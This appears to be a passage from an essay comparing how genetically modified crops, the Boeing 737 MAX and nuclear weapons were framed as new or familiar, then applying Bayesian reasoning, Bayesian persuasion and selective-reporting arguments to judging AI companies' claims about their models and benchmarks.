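A company that sells genetically modified seeds has to present the same plant as both a break from earlier crops and a small step beyond them. Patent law requires an invention to be new. In 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a bacterium that broke down oil, because it was markedly different from any found in nature. Seed companies later patented crops with added genes, which let them forbid farmers to save seeds for planting the next year.

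On food safety, the same companies benefited from the view that these crops were much like any others. In 1986 experts at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, decided that regulators could assess gene-spliced organisms "in generally the same way" as others. In 1993 an OECD group applied the idea to food and called it *substantial equivalence*. If a modified food had nearly the same chemical make-up as its ordinary counterpart, regulators could treat it as equally safe.

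The phrase came from American rules for medical devices, where it meant that a new device didn't differ materially from an older one. Miller (1999), a member of the OECD group and the first head of biotechnology at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), called it a "regulatory shorthand" and said it was never meant as a scientific principle. The FDA used much the same approach without formally adopting the term. From 1992 it didn't routinely review new plant varieties before sale, whatever method breeders had used. It looked more closely if a food contained a substance new to the food supply, or a known allergen in an unexpected place, such as a peanut protein in a potato.

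In October 1999 Erik Millstone, Eric Brunner and Sue Mayer attacked substantial equivalence in the journal *Nature*. According to *Need for Testing of Bioengineered Foods Debated* (Porter, 1999), a report for the US State Department, they argued that chemical similarity was not enough to show that a food was safe, and called for biological, toxicological and immunological tests. They also suggested that the system owed more to the interests of the agriculture industry than to public health.

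Reuters (1999) reported angry replies. Miller accused the critics of inconsistency because they wanted expensive tests for gene-spliced plants but not for "wide crosses", in which conventional breeders combine different species, or even genera, into plants that can't exist in nature. Conventional breeding had also produced potatoes with harmful levels of solanine, a natural poison. This is a strong argument against treating gene splicing as dangerous in itself. It is a weaker defence of the existing tests, because it could equally justify testing more conventional crops.

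Defenders of the principle also disagreed about how much testing it involved. Steve Taylor, who chaired an international panel on the safety of these foods, said regulators used the comparison to identify what was new in a food and then focused on those parts. He added that every modified food went through extensive toxicological testing. Miller defended the FDA's policy by arguing that such tests were usually unnecessary. Companies may have tested their products voluntarily or for other governments, but Taylor's reply could easily lead readers to believe that American law required more testing than it did.

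The framing was worth a lot of money. Alex Avery of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Porter that the proposed tests could cost tens of millions of dollars and reveal little about a food's safety. If he was right about the cost, stricter rules would have hurt small companies most, but lighter rules would still have saved large companies a considerable sum.

Substantial equivalence has held up on the narrow question of whether the food is safe to eat. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops then on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. The European Union was less satisfied with the principle as a basis for approval, and in 2003 it abolished a simplified procedure that had let substantially equivalent modified foods reach the market.

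The modified beans were much the same as ordinary beans as food, but substantial equivalence did not cover how growing them would change farming. Many modified crops can survive glyphosate, a weedkiller, so farmers began to spray it on growing crops year after year. Weeds that could also survive it then spread across much of American farmland.

Comparing a new AI model with its predecessor is less informative than comparing a new soybean with an old one. People had eaten soybeans for centuries before anyone modified them, whereas the older model may be only six months old and have undiscovered faults. Breeders usually add a few known genes, while a new training run can change a model's behaviour in thousands of ways at once. Chemists can list a bean's main nutrients and known toxins, but nobody has a similar list of everything an AI model can do.

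### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing was losing orders to Airbus, which was fitting its A320 with more efficient engines. Designing a new aircraft would have taken years, so Boeing put new engines on the 737, which was first approved in 1967. The US Federal Aviation Administration can approve a changed aircraft by amending the certificate for the original design. The manufacturer must generally meet current standards where it makes significant changes, but can keep to some older standards elsewhere.

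Boeing had an even stronger reason to keep the aircraft familiar to pilots. Airlines didn't want to pay for simulator sessions or take pilots off the schedule to attend them. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX turned out to require simulator training. It also advertised the new engines' fuel savings to the same airlines, so it used both the aircraft's newness and its familiarity to promise them lower costs.

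The new engines were larger and sat further forward and higher on the wing. In some steep manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which tilted part of the tail to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

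The US House transport committee later obtained notes from a June 2013 Boeing meeting, which show that staff worried that describing MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. They proposed presenting it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, a system already on the 737, while continuing to call it MCAS among themselves. The notes are direct evidence of motive, which most of the AI cases lack.

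During testing, Boeing made MCAS more powerful, so that it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6 and act at much lower speeds. The FAA group in charge of pilot training didn't know this when it agreed that the manual didn't need to mention MCAS. Pilots who had flown the previous 737 could switch to the MAX after a short course on a computer.

Two 737 MAX crashes, a Lion Air flight off Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from one sensor set off MCAS. Governments around the world grounded the MAX, and it didn't carry passengers in the United States again until December 2020. By then Boeing had changed the software to compare two sensors, and the FAA required simulator training.

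Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor and the missing information in the manual, but also a badly calibrated replacement part and mistakes by the crew. A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators found that the FAA had not understood MCAS well enough and had examined changes individually without looking closely enough at how they affected the whole aircraft. The House committee blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and concealment, and the FAA's weak supervision.

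An expert committee appointed by the US Department of Transportation concluded that certifying the 737 MAX as a completely new type would not necessarily have made it safer. That is plausible, because a longer review can still miss a danger that the company doesn't disclose. The conclusion complicates the case against the continuity framing. Most of the MAX really was a 737, and an honest manufacturer could have used the amended certificate and still told the FAA how powerful MCAS had become.

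In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, far more than it could have owed Southwest in discounts, to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the agency. A jury acquitted one of them the following year.

An AI company that calls its model a small upgrade may have a similar incentive, as OpenAI may have had with GPT-4.1, but the consequences would usually be harder to see. Two aircraft of the same new model crashed within five months, and investigators recovered their flight recorders, whereas harm from an AI model may be spread across millions of users, with no single place to investigate. MCAS also responded to a false reading as its engineers had programmed it to, but nobody writes an AI model's behaviour line by line, so even a company that discloses everything it knows may leave out the most important fault.

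### Nuclear weapons

American leaders spent much of the 1950s trying to have nuclear weapons treated as ordinary. *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech* quotes the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, telling colleagues in October 1953 that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". Later that month, President Eisenhower approved a policy of considering nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". At a NATO meeting six months later, American officials said allies should now treat them as conventional.

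There were good budgetary reasons to treat nuclear weapons as conventional. One nuclear bomb could replace many soldiers, so Eisenhower could deter the Soviet Union with a smaller, cheaper army. The Air Force, which would deliver most of the bombs, gained money at the Army's expense. In 1958 General James Gavin, who promoted smaller nuclear weapons for the battlefield, listed cost and ease of handling among the reasons they would become conventional.

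Smith (1953), in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*, told Eisenhower that the State and Defense departments interpreted the policy's key sentence differently. Officials could agree to call the bomb an ordinary munition and still disagree about when anyone could use it.

The strategist Bernard Brodie took the opposite view in the 1940s, arguing that nuclear weapons were different in kind, according to *Nuclear Conventional Firebreaks*, from the Washington defence think tank CSBA. Eisenhower used both framings in one speech to the United Nations in December 1953. He warned that nuclear war could destroy civilisation, and also said that atomic weapons had "virtually achieved conventional status" in the American armed forces. Deterrence encourages this combination because the weapon has to seem terrible enough to frighten an enemy and ordinary enough that the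 enemy believes someone might use it.

Dulles's attempt failed. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, the political scientist Tannenwald (2005) attributes this partly to a *nuclear taboo*, her term for the widespread belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong. She distinguishes this belief from the fact that nobody has used them. The taboo isn't a law, since no treaty binding the nuclear powers bans all use, and it allows countries to own the weapons and prepare to fire them.

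Tannenwald accepts that nuclear powers avoided these weapons partly out of fear of retaliation, but she argues that fear isn't the full explanation, because an early form of the taboo appeared before the two superpowers reached a stalemate in the 1960s. She gives much of the credit to peace campaigners, the United Nations and countries without nuclear weapons, who stigmatised the bomb while the United States resisted. If she is right, weaker groups established the framing of nuclear weapons as discontinuous against the wishes of the most powerful country in the world.

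The disagreement was also about morality. Many officers thought that whether a weapon was good or bad depended entirely on how people used it. American diplomats now say something similar about autonomous weapons. For nuclear weapons, the opposing view won: any use was wrong, even a small strike on soldiers in an empty desert.

Tannenwald argues that people had to create the line between nuclear and conventional weapons and then defend it as engineers built smaller bombs. The line does not follow from differences in explosive force. In 1961 the US Army deployed the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon with the force of around 20 tons of TNT. That is less than twice the force of the largest conventional bomb the United States has since dropped, and under one-seven-hundredth of the Hiroshima bomb's. The line was easier to defend because everyone can tell whether a country has used a nuclear weapon,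 whereas a rule allowing "only small ones" would lead to constant argument about what counts as small.

The strength of the taboo is uncertain. In a survey published in 2017, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a hypothetical war with Iran. About 60% of the Americans surveyed approved of a nuclear strike that would kill two million civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. Their answers don't show how people would react to a real war, but the survey suggests that leaders' caution may matter more than public revulsion.

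Dulles also thought it inevitable that smaller nuclear weapons would become conventional, and his error should make people more careful about saying the same of AI. But campaigners may not be able to stigmatise AI in the same way. The nuclear taboo concerns a single, unmistakable act that almost nobody has an everyday reason to commit, whereas more than a billion people already use AI. Nuclear weapons also became infamous after destroying two cities, while campaigners would have to establish a taboo on superintelligence before a disaster. That taboo would have to cover building the technology, since waiting until someone uses it could be too late.

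### New to one audience, familiar to another

| Technology | Who called it new | Who called it familiar | Did the same people say both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Berg and others in 1974–75; Stanford in its patent application | Cohen and others opposing legislation in 1977 | Some did, but evidence had arrived in between |
| Modified crops | Seed companies seeking patents | Seed companies seeking approval, and many regulators | Yes, about the same seeds |
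| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing, selling fuel savings | Boeing, seeking certification and light training | Yes, partly to the same airlines |
| Nuclear weapons | Brodie, campaigners and countries without the bomb | Dulles, military leaders and, at times, Eisenhower | Mostly not |

Modified crops fit the pattern best because the law sets different tests for patents and food safety. A patent examiner asks whether anyone has made the plant before, while a food regulator asks whether it is safe to eat. A company can honestly tell the examiner that the plant is new and the regulator that it is much the same as existing crops. The company still benefits when the two seldom consult each other, because neither has to decide whether the feature that makes the plant new is also the one that might cause harm.

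The scientists in the gene-splicing case were less cynical than they seem. They learned a good deal between 1974 and 1977, which may be why some who were alarmed at first were later reassured. Cohen had also opposed the Asilomar statement two years before Kennedy's bill was in trouble, so he didn't invent his doubts to defeat the bill. Showing that people fit their framing to the audience requires evidence that they made both claims at about the same time, or a record like Boeing's meeting notes.

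The main conflict over nuclear weapons was between people who held opposing views, and the side with more power and money lost. The theory that powerful speakers simply choose whichever framing suits them would have predicted the opposite.

These four cases are famous because people fought over the framing, so we can't use them to estimate how often a claim of familiarity is wrong. But they give us a reason to ask whether other people have the information they need to check such a claim. Cohen's critics could examine his data, and Millstone and his colleagues could argue in public about which tests a food needed. The FAA's training experts couldn't properly question Boeing's comparison of MCAS with Speed Trim, because they didn't know how far MCAS could move the tail.

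## If a framing benefits the speaker, is it less likely to be true?

A claim doesn't become less likely to be true because the speaker gains from it. But if the speaker would probably have made the claim even if it were false, hearing it should change our minds less.

### The genetic fallacy

People commit the *genetic fallacy* when they judge a claim true or false solely by where it came from. *Genetic Fallacy* (2018), a chapter in a book on bad arguments, points out that a claim's history can be informative without settling whether it is true. The related circumstantial *ad hominem* dismisses a position because it serves the speaker's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose studies show that pollution from their factories is within the legal limit. The studies help the industrialists but may still be sound, and someone could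 check by measuring the pollution.

Many replies to AI warnings risk treating the speaker's motive as evidence that the warning is false. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) treats insiders' warnings of extinction as a bid for investment. Even if every insider had that motive, it would explain only why they give the warning, not how dangerous AI is.

The speaker's interest matters more when we can't check the claim ourselves. LibreTexts' *Genetic Fallacy* counts an appeal to origins as a fallacy only when the origin is irrelevant to the claim. If the only evidence for a "step change" is a company's word, how the company decides what to say is relevant. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford treat an argument's strength as a matter of degree and calculate it with Bayes' rule.

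### How much is a company's word worth?

Bayes' rule compares how often a speaker would make a claim if it were true with how often they would make it if it were false. Suppose 30% of a company's new models are real leaps, and it announces a leap for 95% of those and for 60% of its ordinary models. Out of 1,000 models, it correctly announces 285 leaps and wrongly announces 420. Since 285 of the 705 announcements are right, hearing one should raise our belief that a model is a real leap from 30% to about 40%.

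| Who speaks | What they say | How often, if it is a leap | How often, if it isn't | Our belief in a leap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | "Leap" | 95% | 60% | 40% |
| Company | "No leap" | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| Independent evaluator | "Leap" | 80% | 10% | 77% |
| Independent evaluator | "No leap" | 20% | 90% | 9% |

The company recognises real leaps more often than the evaluator does, but its claim of a leap is weaker evidence because it raises so many false alarms. Its denial of a leap is slightly stronger evidence than the evaluator's, because a company that usually boasts would probably have claimed a leap if there had been one.

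These numbers are invented, but the company's claim of a leap is weak evidence for one if the company makes that claim somewhat more often when it is true. If the company called every model a leap, our estimate would stay at 30%. We should lower it only if companies claim a leap more often when there isn't one. That could happen if companies with real leaps kept quiet to avoid regulators while companies with dull models needed publicity. Anyone who treats hype as a sign of a weak model has to argue that something like this is happening.

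Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* imagines someone hired to argue that one box, rather than another, contains a diamond. The arguer's conclusion is evidence only of which box's owner paid more. *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) replies that false claims are harder to argue convincingly, so a convincing case from a paid arguer is still weak evidence for the claim. By the same reasoning, a feeble case can be evidence against it. If a company could choose from hundreds of benchmarks and found only one that showed a leap, its announcement should probably lower our confidence in the leap.

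Ball (2026) goes further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, saying that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. It may well make them say "leap" too readily, but they also see models that nobody outside has tested. If an outsider knows nothing and says "leap" half the time, whatever the truth, hearing them say it would leave our belief at 30%. Ball's claim that most of the industry's predictions have been wrong is a better argument, because a speaker's record is evidence of how often they raise false alarms.

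### Choosing the test

Companies usually support their claims with test results, and they choose the tests. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a speaker can gain from this choice even if the audience is perfectly rational and knows what the speaker is doing.

"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. The judge thinks 30% of defendants are guilty and will convict if guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must by law report whatever he finds. A perfect investigation would convict 30 defendants out of 100. Instead, he designs one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. It therefore points to 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. Each of these 60 is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts them all.

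The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and her beliefs are correct throughout. She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, but she would have been right just as often if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation, so the prosecutor gets all the benefit.

An AI company can do the same with a benchmark. Suppose 30 of its 100 models are leaps, and a customer will buy a model only if it is at least 50% likely to be one. If the benchmark score jumps for every leap and for three in seven ordinary models, the company sells 60 models instead of 30, without lying or hiding anything. All-or-nothing scoring, which can turn steady gains into a sudden jump, could produce a benchmark like this.

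This works because the customer makes a yes-or-no decision. Raising the customer's belief from 30% to 50% wins a sale, while lowering it from 30% to zero loses no sale, since the customer wasn't going to buy at 30%. If an investor instead paid in proportion to the chance of a leap, the company would get half the full price for 60 models, which is no better than the full price for 30. We should therefore be most careful about the choice of metric when someone has to make a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a model is over a legal threshold.

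Kamenica and Gentzkow found something similar for a lobbyist who pays for a study to influence a politician, where the politician can choose any policy on a sliding scale. Depending on how far their aims differ, the lobbyist generally does best with either a study that reveals everything or no study at all. Yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest this may be because the intended readers are not fully rational, because lobbyists distort the results afterwards, or because their example leaves out some other incentive.

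### Unpublished results

The judge knows which investigation the prosecutor ran, but people who read an AI announcement rarely know which tests the company ran and didn't publish. Those unpublished tests can completely change what the published results mean. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of a coin that is equally likely to be one that lands heads two-thirds of the time or one that lands heads one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads.

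Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. If the speaker had planned to report those three flips whatever happened, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker instead reported every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 against it. Three record benchmark scores are likewise impressive if the company named those three benchmarks beforehand, and much less so if it ran ten and published the best three.

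Chatbot Arena ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which is better. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. If 27 versions were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high.

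Testing many versions is a sensible way to choose a product, as long as customers get the version that tests best. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

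Some evidence suggests that selective reporting isn't a large problem overall. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared nine benchmarks on which leading companies had published scores with ten on which they hadn't. It found no statistically significant sign that companies had trained for the published benchmarks or reported them strategically. Nineteen benchmarks are too few to rule out a modest effect, but the result is a good reason not to assume that every published score is inflated.

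### Costly signals and statements against interest

LeCun's remark is more convincing than it would be from a rival, because it reflects badly on a laboratory where he had been a senior scientist. People call this a *statement against interest*. But he had already left Meta, so he had less to lose than a current employee would.

Actions can also be evidence. A *costly signal* is one that people would be less willing to send if its message were false. The economist Michael Spence's classic example is a degree, from which employers can infer something about ability because less able people find it harder to earn. If everyone found a degree equally hard to earn, employers could infer nothing about ability from it, however hard it was.

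Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is a good test of this idea. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he gave up his equity to leave, and *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that he would have received it two months later. Someone who didn't believe the warning would have had good reason to wait, so his departure is strong evidence that he was sincere. It is much weaker evidence that he was right, because a sincere but mistaken researcher would also have left. He also gained an audience, since his posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

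Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger still worked there and was in a good position to know whether a plan existed, so his answer is better evidence on that question than Coxon's resignation. It is weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, which nobody can look up.

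Hubinger's admission also may not have been against Anthropic's interest. It might worry customers, but it could also attract safety researchers and strengthen the company's case for regulation. Serazio makes a similar point about warnings of extinction. In an example from Kamenica and Gentzkow, a car dealer profits by telling some customers that a car isn't right for them, because the others then trust him more and will pay more.

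Denying a leap can also serve several interests. OpenAI's statement that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" sounds modest, but the company also gave it as the reason for skipping a safety report. In the earlier calculation, "no leap" lowered our belief in a leap to 5% because the company almost never said it about a real leap. If the company also wants to avoid safety rules, it might say "no leap" about 50% of its real leaps and 70% of its ordinary models, and our belief would then fall only to 23%.

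Before treating a statement as an admission, we need to ask who else was listening and what the speaker wanted from them. The same questions apply to actions that involve a sacrifice, such as Anthropic's six-week training delay.

### Critics have interests too

Marx (2026) also treats the warnings as a sales pitch in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*. The news outlet Zeteo sold that essay to subscribers the day after it ran one by Nate Soares that took the opposite view, so it could profit from the argument whichever side was right.

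In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) dismisses insiders' warnings as "criti-hype", or self-criticism that promotes the product's power. The essay is on the website of Pull the Plug, a campaign that asks visitors for donations, but that doesn't make it wrong. Jones fairly complains that journalists repeat estimates such as a 10% chance of extinction without asking for evidence. The essay's list of failed technology predictions is less convincing. It includes Bill Gates's 2004 claim that spam would disappear within two years, which is almost no evidence about Hubinger's judgement.

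Researchers who expose companies' mistakes can have interests as well. Many of the researchers behind *The Leaderboard Illusion* worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. They disclosed this and said they began investigating after noticing that Chatbot Arena showed users Cohere's model less often than its rivals' models. Their interest explains why they investigated, but their findings are based on data from 2 million comparisons between models, and people with no stake in Cohere can examine much of it.

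The same arithmetic applies to sceptics. A critic might say "just hype" about 95% of ordinary models and 60% of real leaps. Hearing "just hype" from this critic should lower our belief in a leap only from 30% to about 21%. But if the critic says "this one is real", our belief should rise to 77%, as much as if the independent evaluator had said it.

Yudkowsky warns that people can abuse the idea of filtered evidence to ignore any argument they dislike. Someone who knows a subject well has usually already heard the best evidence for their own side, so they can't assume that a biased opponent is hiding more of it. They still have to explain the facts the opponent presents.

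### What can a reader check?

It helps to check whether the company chose its metric before it saw the results. Leading medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial publicly before they enrol anyone, which makes it harder to change the question afterwards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) recommends that AI developers announce in advance what kind of evidence would suggest a substantial rise in risk. Developers could still change their minds, but they would have to do so openly.

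Without such an announcement, readers can check whether competitors use the same benchmark. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) took the benchmarks in five companies' release reports and kept those that appeared in at least two. This excludes benchmarks that only one company uses, though companies across the industry can still prefer tests that make their models look good.

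The baseline needs checking as well, because a company or researcher can make a result look like an improvement by understating the older model's score. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate seven papers that claimed reinforcement learning had improved models' reasoning. The replicators didn't find the improvements, because the papers had reported scores for the original models that were much too low. A reader can check the baseline by looking for the older model's score in an earlier source, preferably one from before anyone had a reason to understate it.

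An independent test can change our belief a great deal. If the company in the earlier example says "leap" and the evaluator agrees, our belief rises to 84%, but if the evaluator disagrees, it falls to 13%, assuming the two don't tend to make the same mistakes. *GardenBench* (2026) describes a real disagreement. Google reported that a Gemini model scored 71.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while outside researchers got 65.2%. The lower score isn't necessarily right, since outsiders may use different settings or, as with Mythos Preview, an unfinished version of the model. It also helps to know who paid for the test. OpenAI advertised its o3 model with results from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark whose development it had funded.

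Readers can also compare what a speaker tells different audiences, such as customers, investors, regulators and courts. Different emphasis is normal and can be honest. It matters most when one audience would have decided differently if it had heard what the speaker told another. The FAA's training experts, for example, might well have decided differently if they had known what Boeing's engineers knew about MCAS.
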